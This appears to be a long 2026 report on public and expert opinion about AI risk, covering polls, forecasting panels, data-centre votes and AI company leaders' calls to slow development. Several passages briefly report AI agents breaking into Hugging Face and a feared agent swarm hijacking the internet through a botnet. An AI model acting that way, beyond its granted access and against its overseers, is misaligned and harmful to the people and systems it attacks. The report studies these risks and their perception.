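Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, has the best-known figure on catastrophe. Interviewers asked a national sample of adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those surveyed, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all.

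The words "could potentially" cover even a tiny chance, so someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still reasonably be concerned about it. In March, Quinnipiac had asked how concerned people were about AI in general, and the same share, 38%, were very concerned. Since people were no more likely to be very concerned about extinction than about AI in general, some respondents were probably expressing the same general unease both times.

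A question about expectations gives a much lower number. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June. Of those voters, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% of the full sample thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two.

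Voters who expect AI to end badly may care about it without naming it as a priority. They could choose only two issues, and someone who is struggling to pay the rent may choose the cost of living. She may also think that no election will change the outcome. But the result shows that believing in catastrophe has little effect on people's political priorities.

The pace of AI development worries most people. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC Center poll of 2,140 adults conducted between 24 and 28 September. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. Those who said it was too fast may have had different reasons. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is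 losing his job. He can picture self-driving trucks on the interstate day and night.

Another question in the AP-NORC poll is closer to the fear of catastrophe. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a separate rating, about as many said the same about protecting workers.

Some people bring up catastrophe unprompted. In April, YouGov had an AI interviewer talk to 1,184 American adults, first asking what they would say to the leaders of the biggest AI companies. Long-term existential risk came up in 20% of the interviews, privacy in 21%, and work and the economy in 29%. YouGov defined existential risk broadly enough to include AI weapons and AI that escapes human control.

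That 20% is probably higher than it would be in an ordinary poll. The participants had volunteered to chat with an AI and were not representative of the country. Imagining a meeting with the heads of AI companies may also bring large dangers to mind, and participants could raise several worries in a conversation of up to 12 questions. Even so, people don't express this fear only because pollsters suggest it.

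### Hackers, terrorists and rogue AI

Pollsters have asked far more about jobs than about the dangerous capabilities in the companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic's list of harms came fairly close to covering these capabilities, because it included criminal use, surveillance, terrorism and AI "going rogue". More people worried about each of the first three than about rogue AI. The answers don't show whether people who marked terrorism were thinking of biological weapons, or whether those who marked criminal use were thinking of hackers or of fake phone calls from a grandchild. Cybercrime does worry people when it is listed separately, as it was in the 2023 British survey that the UCL team used for comparison.

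Americans also fear human misuse of AI more than AI itself. When Quinnipiac asked in September which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The June executive order is mainly about foreign adversaries and criminals, which matches the majority's priorities. But a third is a large share to put the danger from AI itself first, especially since many of them may never have seen an agent at work.

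According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In Anthropic's earlier survey, fewer than half worried about AI going rogue. Part of the increase may be real, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between the two polls. The method probably matters too, because Anthropic's respondents had to mark a harm as a personal concern before they could rate it, and people with a vague worry could easily skip it.

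Advocacy groups ask more specific questions, but often ones that are hard to say no to. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters, questioned on 10 and 11 June, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, an idea that seems to have no drawbacks. Americans were more divided about a military use that may have advantages. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% opposed letting the military use AI to select targets and 36% supported it.

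Support for halting AI development depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, reported that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe. Quinnipiac offered four options in September 2026, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. The polls differ in wording and year, but many people who would accept a pause evidently prefer a slowdown when offered one.

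### What the wording changes

Roser compared five recent American surveys that used random samples and asked for an overall opinion of AI. In all five, more people were negative than positive. Figures from three of the surveys show how much a middle answer affects the results.

| Survey | Choice offered | Negative | In between | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | More concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both | 52% | 37% | 9% |
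| Gallup, May 2026 | More harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | More harm than good, or more good than harm | 55% | Not offered | 34% |

Gallup and Quinnipiac asked nearly the same question, but Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and its share of positive answers was almost four times as high as Gallup's. Quinnipiac also asked about people's day-to-day lives, while Gallup asked about society. The ratio of negative to positive answers ranged from nearly six to one in Pew's survey to less than two to one in Quinnipiac's.

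Strong feelings are mostly negative too. In October, Ipsos polled 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post on whether AI was good or bad for society. Roser reports that 17% called it "extremely bad" and 2% "extremely good".

Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement since 2021, so its figures are better for tracking change. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. It was 52% again in June 2026, although frontier models had improved greatly in between. Most people probably judge AI by what they see of it at work, at school and online, where they can't see a model's ability to break into a network.

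Pew's June survey took place a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so it can't show any reaction to it. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports a later survey of 5,273 adults, conducted between 12 and 18 October. The share who thought AI was moving too fast had risen, and the shares who expected it to harm the environment and school education had risen sharply. The last two worries have little to do with rogue agents, even though the survey followed a summer full of news about such agents.

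Democrats and Republicans differ more over AI than they used to. In Eom and colleagues' October 2025 survey, they were almost equally likely to see AI as very risky for society. In September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from the same month, found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. The questions differed, so these polls can't measure how quickly the gap opened. Most Republicans still want AI to develop more slowly, although their president defends the current pace.

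### Young people and heavy users

Pew's national average has stayed steady, but young adults have become more worried about AI and middle-aged adults less so. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42%, the lowest of any age group, to 55%. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%.

Gallup found a similar shift, with 47% of adults under 30 now thinking AI does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025. Jobs are an obvious reason, since people starting their careers have the most working years ahead of them. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of Generation Z, born between 1997 and 2008, expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 57% of those born before 1946.

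Young people are more likely than older people to say they know a great deal about AI, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain their pessimism. Across all ages, 50% of those who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more likely to be very excited (12% against 3%), so they seem to have stronger feelings about AI, both positive and negative.

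In Anthropic's survey, by contrast, heavier users of AI were less worried. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% worried about job loss and 46% about cognitive dependency, compared with 70% and 62% of those who never used it. The roughly 6% of Americans who used AI daily both at work and at home were less worried than the general public about each of the 20 harms.

Heavy users of AI may worry less because using it reassures them, perhaps by showing them its limits. Or people who like new technology may both use AI more and worry about it less. Nearly two-thirds of the heaviest users described themselves as early adopters, against 30% of the public, and Anthropic thinks this probably explains the difference in worry. If so, getting more people to use AI won't necessarily reassure them. Heavy users want the government involved in AI about as much as everyone else does.

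The people with the most reason to worry about depending on AI may be the least worried. Anthropic asked how disruptive it would be if AI became unavailable tomorrow. About a fifth of those who worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who didn't worry. A worker who has handed much of her job to an AI system may simply regard it as a good tool.

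### Richer countries are more afraid

Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. According to GZERO Media (2026), just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between states. Common fears included job loss, misuse by bad actors and loss of human control over advanced systems. Many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

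That is far more than the 6% of American voters who named AI as a top-two issue in Jain's poll, even though Americans were among the most pessimistic respondents in Public First's. Public First asked about the next five years, which leads people to think about what is coming, while Jain asked about political issues, which makes them think of current prices and wars. Public First may also have let respondents name more concerns.

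The United States and Canada had the most negative balance of opinion on whether AI would make society better or worse, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigeria had the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found a similar pattern, with people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future.

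People are more worried about AI in countries where more people use it, even though the heaviest users within the United States are less worried than other Americans. Both can be true because countries differ in more than how often people use AI. An office worker in Toronto with a good salary has a lot to lose if AI can do her job, while a young programmer in Lagos may see AI as a way to sell his work abroad. GZERO Media reports that optimism in developing countries often comes from hopes of economic growth and wider opportunities, while concern about white-collar and entry-level jobs is especially acute in rich countries.

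Sampling may exaggerate the contrast. In poorer countries, international polls often reach mainly educated city-dwellers, who are likely to gain more from AI than the rest of the population. Surveys by several firms show the same contrast, but they could share this bias if the firms use similar methods.

### Votes against data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states could act on their worries by voting on 41 local measures that would restrict data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They sided against data centres in nearly every one, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

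Opponents of data centres were worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). Polls before the vote had found similar concerns. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. Of the opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. Quinnipiac offered only these three reasons, so its poll could not record whether people opposed data centres because of what AI models might do.

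The effect of energy bills on support for data centres is better evidence about motives. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of respondents supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed one. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Those who withdrew their support did so because of the cost of electricity. Anyone who opposed data centres for fear of superintelligence would presumably have opposed them at any price.

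Some voters may have had both reasons, because companies need data centres to train stronger models and enough local bans could slow them down. But the reported motives are about living next to a data centre or sharing its power grid. The ballot measures show that people will vote against the AI industry when it affects their bills and water, but they are poor evidence that people will vote against a dangerous capability.

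### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the 2026 midterms. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, calls AI a newly prominent issue and reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. These are close to the worries people choose from lists in polls, and politicians have good reason to find out what worries voters.

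*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), by the publication Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and the ballot measures. It also reported that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups that favour AI safety did well. The swing to the Democrats was so strong that it is hard to tell how much of this had to do with AI.

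Before the election, 71% of respondents in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) said they preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails for AI. But a voter who wants guardrails can still choose a candidate because of the economy. Many voters also had no obvious way to express their concern. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

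### Worried people keep using AI

AI use has grown while public opinion of AI has worsened. The share of Americans who have used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72%, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that daily use in private life rose from 14% to 21% of adults between April and November 2025, and daily use at work rose from 15% to 23%.

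People can use AI and still mean what they tell pollsters, because giving it up would do nothing about most of the fears in the polls. An accountant who stops using a chatbot doesn't lower the risk of human extinction, and her employer may replace her sooner. Fear of losing a job is even a reason to learn to use AI. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers report, says people adopt it because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us", and only the first two reasons suggest that they like it.

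Cognitive dependency is different, because a person can avoid it by using AI less. If people who fear it do cut back, this could partly explain why non-users worry about it more than daily users do.

People also set limits on what they will let AI do. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or faster medical treatment. For each of these decisions, between 45% and 54% thought AI should have no part in it.

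## Asked the same question, how far apart are the groups, and why?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) puts the same questions about AI to experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments). In spring 2026 the experts thought AI would more likely than not cause a deadly or very costly disaster by 2050. The public thought it probably wouldn't, even though polls have long found the public gloomier about AI than experts are. Both results make sense if the public expects AI to be less capable than experts do, since weaker AI would bring fewer benefits and have fewer ways to cause a disaster.

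### The panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP in June 2025. It invited experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). At least one of the first three surveys was completed by 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Not everyone answers every survey, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

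Panel members put in more effort than most people do for a poll. The institute pays experts up to $2,000 a year and awards prizes for accurate forecasts. On each of the first three surveys, the typical superforecaster spent 90 minutes, the typical expert 44 and the typical member of the public 29. The prizes can do little to improve forecasts about 2050 or 2100, because nobody can score them for decades.

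### Disaster and catastrophe

In the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results but not the number of people who answered.

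Such an event could be far smaller than human extinction. A single plane crash could kill more than 50 people, and the question covers almost 25 years. Forecasters most often expected the disaster to come from errors AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

Assuming the event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would come by 2035. For experts, this implies an overall chance of about 16% by 2031 (62% × 25%), though multiplying medians from two questions gives only a rough answer.

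The institute then asked about a global catastrophe directly caused by AI, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (more than 800 million people today) within five years. Experts gave a forecast for each of two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

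| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is correct for the two later dates. The ratio for 2030 is more than twelve, but it depends on the median expert's forecast of 0.08%, or one in 1,250, and people find such small chances hard to judge. If the median expert had answered 0.2%, that ratio would also have been five. The difference by 2030 is less than one percentage point, compared with eight points by 2100.

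Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected governments to respond to smaller disasters by requiring protective measures before one could grow that large.

The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. The institute also calculated what share of each expert's total risk estimate came from AI. The median was about two-thirds with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

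### Cybercrime, restrictions and democracy

Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. The median expert expected reported losses in 2031 to reach $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Many forecasters thought deception using deepfakes and messages tailored to each victim would be a main cause. Companies leave this kind of ordinary fraud out of their safety frameworks.

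The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that by 2030 the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts gave 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later came closer to counting because officials asked for it before the public had the model, but OpenAI describes that delay as voluntary.

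Experts also worried about what governments might do with AI. Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian, according to the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index. The median expert expected that number to stay about the same until 2040, but gave a roughly 25% chance that it would be at least four if AI progress is rapid. Experts who expected an increase thought AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

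### Small differences between kinds of expert

The summary of the ninth survey doesn't break down experts' answers by profession. In the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and few were statistically significant. Those surveys were mainly about AI's progress and adoption, so the groups could still differ over catastrophe. The surveys were also small. The second had 57 industry professionals and 63 computer scientists, so a moderate difference would be easy to miss.

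The panel is even less informative about the staff of frontier labs. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. People at leading labs made up 18% of the experts the institute set out to survey but 8% of those who answered the first survey. The institute gives their answers extra weight to make up for this, but weighting cannot correct the results if the lab staff who didn't respond think differently from those who did.

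### Similar risks, different benefits

The best-known comparison of experts and the public is an older survey, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). It covered 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October that year. The experts lived in the United States and had written papers for, or spoken at, one of 21 AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, and 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

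Experts and the public were much closer on some harms than on others. Among experts, 70% were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66% of the public. Biased decisions concerned 55% of both groups to that degree. The groups were far apart on job loss (25% of experts and 56% of the public) and on people losing connection with one another (37% and 57%).

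Experts sometimes expect more disruption than the public does. In the same survey, 62% of experts thought AI would lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Some of the public's optimism about particular jobs may come from doubting that AI will be able to do them.

A study by Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard, published in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2025, sorted people by how they rated both the risks and the benefits of AI. It used a statistical method that finds groups of people with similar answers. O’Donovan and colleagues summarise the results for 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public:

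| View of AI | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent: high risks, high benefits | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Sceptical: high risks, low benefits | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Positive: low risks, high benefits | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous: middling on both | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent: low on both | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The scientists and the public hardly differed on risk, with 50.4% and 46.5% seeing high risks (the sum of the first two rows). But 61.5% of the scientists saw high benefits, compared with 25.6% of the public. The UCL survey found a similar pattern among AI researchers and the British public.

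The scientists answered in spring 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so their opinions may have changed. Newer polls suggest the public's opinions have changed less. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found similar patterns among American adults in 2022 and October 2025. According to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 57% of Americans rated the risks as high in 2025, 25% rated the benefits as high, and 15% rated both high.

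A small part of the gap between experts and the public arises because most of the experts surveyed were men. In McClain and colleagues' survey, 63% of male experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of female experts. If half the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still far above the public's 17%.

### Why a gloomier public gives a lower forecast

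The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's eighth survey, which covered AI's overall effects and the speed of progress in April and May 2026. The results appear below, next to the disaster forecast.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
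| Median year when AI reliably does software tasks that take an expert eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Median chance of an AI-driven disaster by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The superforecasters were both the most hopeful about AI and the most likely to expect a disaster. These views are compatible because an overall opinion of AI covers its effects on medicine, work and friendship, while the disaster question counts only events that kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion.

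The public expects slower progress, and slower progress makes a disaster less likely. Experts' median estimates for a catastrophe by 2100 are 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Suppose two people accept both estimates and, for simplicity, consider only those two speeds. One thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance, so their forecast for a catastrophe is 6%. The other thinks it has a 10% chance, so their forecast is 2.8%. The first forecast is more than twice the second, even though both people agree on how dangerous AI would be at each speed.

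The second person could still be much gloomier about AI. Many of the public's worries, such as losing a job or becoming unable to think for oneself, don't require very powerful AI and don't count as a disaster in LEAP's question. In the eighth survey, 39% of the public thought AI would make people worse at difficult decisions, while 58.3% of experts thought it would make them better.

An earlier study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), found the same combination. It asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate 71 possible developments in AI. The experts thought the developments were more likely to happen than the public did, but also less risky and more useful.

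LEAP's members of the public are not typical Americans, even after the institute adjusts their answers to match the population. Most had taken part in its earlier research and had been unusually engaged. Of this group, 42% were positive about AI's effect on the country, compared with 17% of the adults McClain and colleagues surveyed. Different answer options may explain some of this gap, but LEAP's public is probably less gloomy than the country as a whole. The contrast between the public and experts also appears within LEAP, so it can't just be the result of comparing two different samples.

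Careless answers probably don't explain the public's lower forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not, and neither group consistently expected faster progress.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologist Paul Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of Risk* describes two main qualities that help explain why people fear some dangers more than others, which are how dreaded and how unknown a risk is. A dreaded risk feels uncontrollable, could kill many people at once and threatens people who didn't choose it. An unknown risk is new, hard to observe and slow to show its effects. The public's sense of danger depended heavily on dread, while experts' judgments were closer to expected annual deaths. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the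 riskiest, while experts ranked it 20th.

If AI follows this pattern, the public should see it as riskier than experts do, fear its strangest and deadliest effects most, and become calmer as it grows familiar. The evidence for the first prediction is mixed. The public is more concerned than excited about AI, but in Bao's study it was no more likely than the scientists to see high risks. Contrary to the second prediction, people choosing from a list pick job loss more often than rogue AI.

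Growing familiarity has not reassured people much either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center tested whether Americans had a low opinion of AI scientists because the field was new. Americans' opinion of these scientists didn't improve significantly between 2024 and 2025, although AI became more common in everyday life. They were bothered instead by the idea that AI science was causing unintended consequences.

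Experience with AI may still matter for individuals. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, experience, and innovation*, found that Americans' concerns were related to whether they had used a chatbot, how much they trusted science, and whether they preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, likewise start from a theory that people's opinions on different risks express a general worldview. If they are right, using a chatbot won't necessarily reassure someone who dislikes new technology in general.

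Slovic's work is most useful for explaining why people can dread something without thinking it likely. In one poll, nearly three in four Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, while LEAP's public respondents put the chance of a far smaller disaster at only 35%.

### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance of nuclear missiles and developed a theory of how confidence in a technology varies with distance from it. Engineers who worked on the guidance systems knew their weaknesses and doubted their accuracy. People one step away, who relied on the missiles but didn't design them, were confident. Critics further away also had doubts. MacKenzie called this dip in uncertainty in the middle group the "certainty trough".

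For AI, the theory predicts that people who build frontier models and outsiders will both be unsure about the models, while people who use or promote them without building them will be more confident. The evidence on outsiders fits. A third of the public told McClain and colleagues that they didn't know whether AI would benefit or harm them, and almost half of the public in Bao's study had middling views of both risks and benefits.

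The evidence about researchers is weaker. O'Donovan and colleagues say their survey supports the idea that "distance lends enchantment", with more uncertainty among those closest to the technology. But the survey mainly shows that researchers disagree with one another, which they could do even if each of them felt certain. Murphy and colleagues measured disagreement and individual uncertainty separately, and found that each accounted for about half of the variation in experts' forecasts across their questions. O'Donovan's team also surveyed mostly university researchers, many of whom may belong in the middle of MacKenzie's trough because they use or study frontier models without building them.

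Some lab staff are worried about AI, though they are closer to frontier models than anyone else. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed July's statement, and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. This counts against the simpler claim that distance from the models makes people more alarmed, because lab staff would then be the calmest group.

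MacKenzie's theory fits them more easily, because engineers who know how a system fails have reason to doubt that they can control it. Some of the signers' comments seem to express this doubt. Nicholas Joseph of Anthropic, for instance, didn't know where the automation of the company's research would stop. But the theory is about uncertainty, and people who are unsure about a technology could also be unsure of its benefits.

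The signers may not be typical, so the average lab employee could still be less alarmed than the average citizen. But distance from the models can't explain why some of the people closest to them are so frightened.

### Knowledge of safety arguments

People who know the arguments about loss of control might be more afraid because they understand them. In Field's survey, researchers familiar with the main safety concepts were a little less likely to call the risks overstated. AI risk specialists also give high estimates. Almost all of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had worked on AI risk for at least two years. They thought five of the 24 risks would each have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome even if society took practical steps to reduce the dangers. The five included dangerous capabilities, the centralisation of power, and inequality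 and unemployment.

The specialists seem more pessimistic than LEAP's experts, whose answers imply about a 16% chance of any AI-driven disaster by 2031. The two studies defined their outcomes differently, though. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the specialists' study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A slow loss of privacy could therefore count as a catastrophe in that study but not as a disaster in LEAP's question.

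Worry may also come first and lead people to the arguments. Of the experts who answered LEAP's survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a category in which LEAP includes anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. That was twice their share of the experts LEAP had set out to survey. When the institute gave their answers less weight to correct for this, the overall results hardly changed. This small test suggests that people who know the safety arguments well don't forecast very differently from other experts, at least about AI's progress and adoption.

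People's expectations of what AI will be able to do may matter more than which arguments they have read. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Three-quarters of the group put the chance of such machines leading to extremely bad outcomes above 10%. In the UCL survey, too, researchers who thought human-level AI was inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry.

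### Access to unreleased models

Lab staff can use models that outsiders have not seen. If their fear comes from these models, staff should become worried earlier than outside experts, and outsiders should catch up once they learn what the models can do.

LEAP's eighth survey happened to show how far behind outsiders can be. One question used METR's measure of the longest software task a model can complete 80% of the time, where a task's length is the time it takes a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, nearly matching the experts' forecast.

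When the survey opened, Anthropic's staff had already worked for two months with a model about twice as capable, on this measure, as the best one in METR's published results. Outside experts knew in April that the model existed and was good at hacking, but the example still makes it more plausible that staff expect faster progress partly because they have already seen some of it.

Seeing a stronger model doesn't necessarily make people afraid of it. An engineer might be delighted that Mythos can do three hours of her work. In November, Axios reported doubts about whether the strongest unreleased models can be released safely, which are more direct evidence of fear.

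People without access to unreleased models can also be very worried about AI. Only nine of the 272 AI risk specialists worked at a frontier company, and superforecasters gave a higher chance of disaster than LEAP's experts did. Access may still explain when lab staff become alarmed and what alarms them.

### Professional interest

People who earn their living from AI have a reason to think well of it. If this affects their judgment, people in industry should be less worried than those in universities, and both should be less worried than the public. McClain and colleagues found some support for this. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. In the UCL survey, researchers in firms were also more likely to think the public worries too much.

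Self-interest may also help explain why experts are so much less worried about jobs. An AI researcher and a truck driver may both expect the technology to replace truck drivers. The driver has more reason to worry, because he could lose his job while the researcher may still expect her salary to rise.

Self-interest explains the LEAP results less well, because industry staff and other experts gave similar forecasts. It also predicts that lab employees with valuable shares will keep quiet about the dangers, and many did not. The explanation could be stretched to cover alarm as well as reassurance, on the grounds that frightening claims make a company's product sound powerful, but then no survey result could count against it.

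## Are the companies' warnings sincere, and how does the public take them?

In the autumn of 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said publicly that their own technology was becoming dangerous. At least some of them probably meant it, since their companies accepted delays and disclosures that put them at some disadvantage. The companies also had shares to sell and strong preferences about how they would be regulated. The best experiments suggest that warnings of catastrophe make people worry more about catastrophe without reducing their worry about present harms.

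### What the leaders asked for

Amodei's (2026) first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, appeared on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. Second, he was alarmed by the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which he thought had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

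His plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, much as some banks have government supervisors working on their premises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, those governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. So did OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), which reports that the evaluators would get offices, access badges and company laptops.

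Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak to deceive or attack anyone, so researchers could have learned little from the extra time. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes another year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

In his second essay, which announced the delay to Anthropic's next training run, Amodei outlined a law for frontier companies. It would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, and would control the pace of frontier development more generally. He said Anthropic would stop building AI if it came to believe that nobody could build it safely.

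Altman also wants AI to progress more slowly than it could. He accepted that monitoring and safety arguments have significant costs and wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, asked for mandatory national safety requirements, including common tests and clear rules for reporting incidents.

Other leaders opposed an industry-wide slowdown. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive trusts the market to keep AI safe. Zuckerberg argued that companies already have a strong reason to build obedient agents because customers won't use one that ignores what they ask. He said Meta had delayed its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns without asking anyone else to do the same. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said a company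 should pause if it finds a product unsafe, but that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can".

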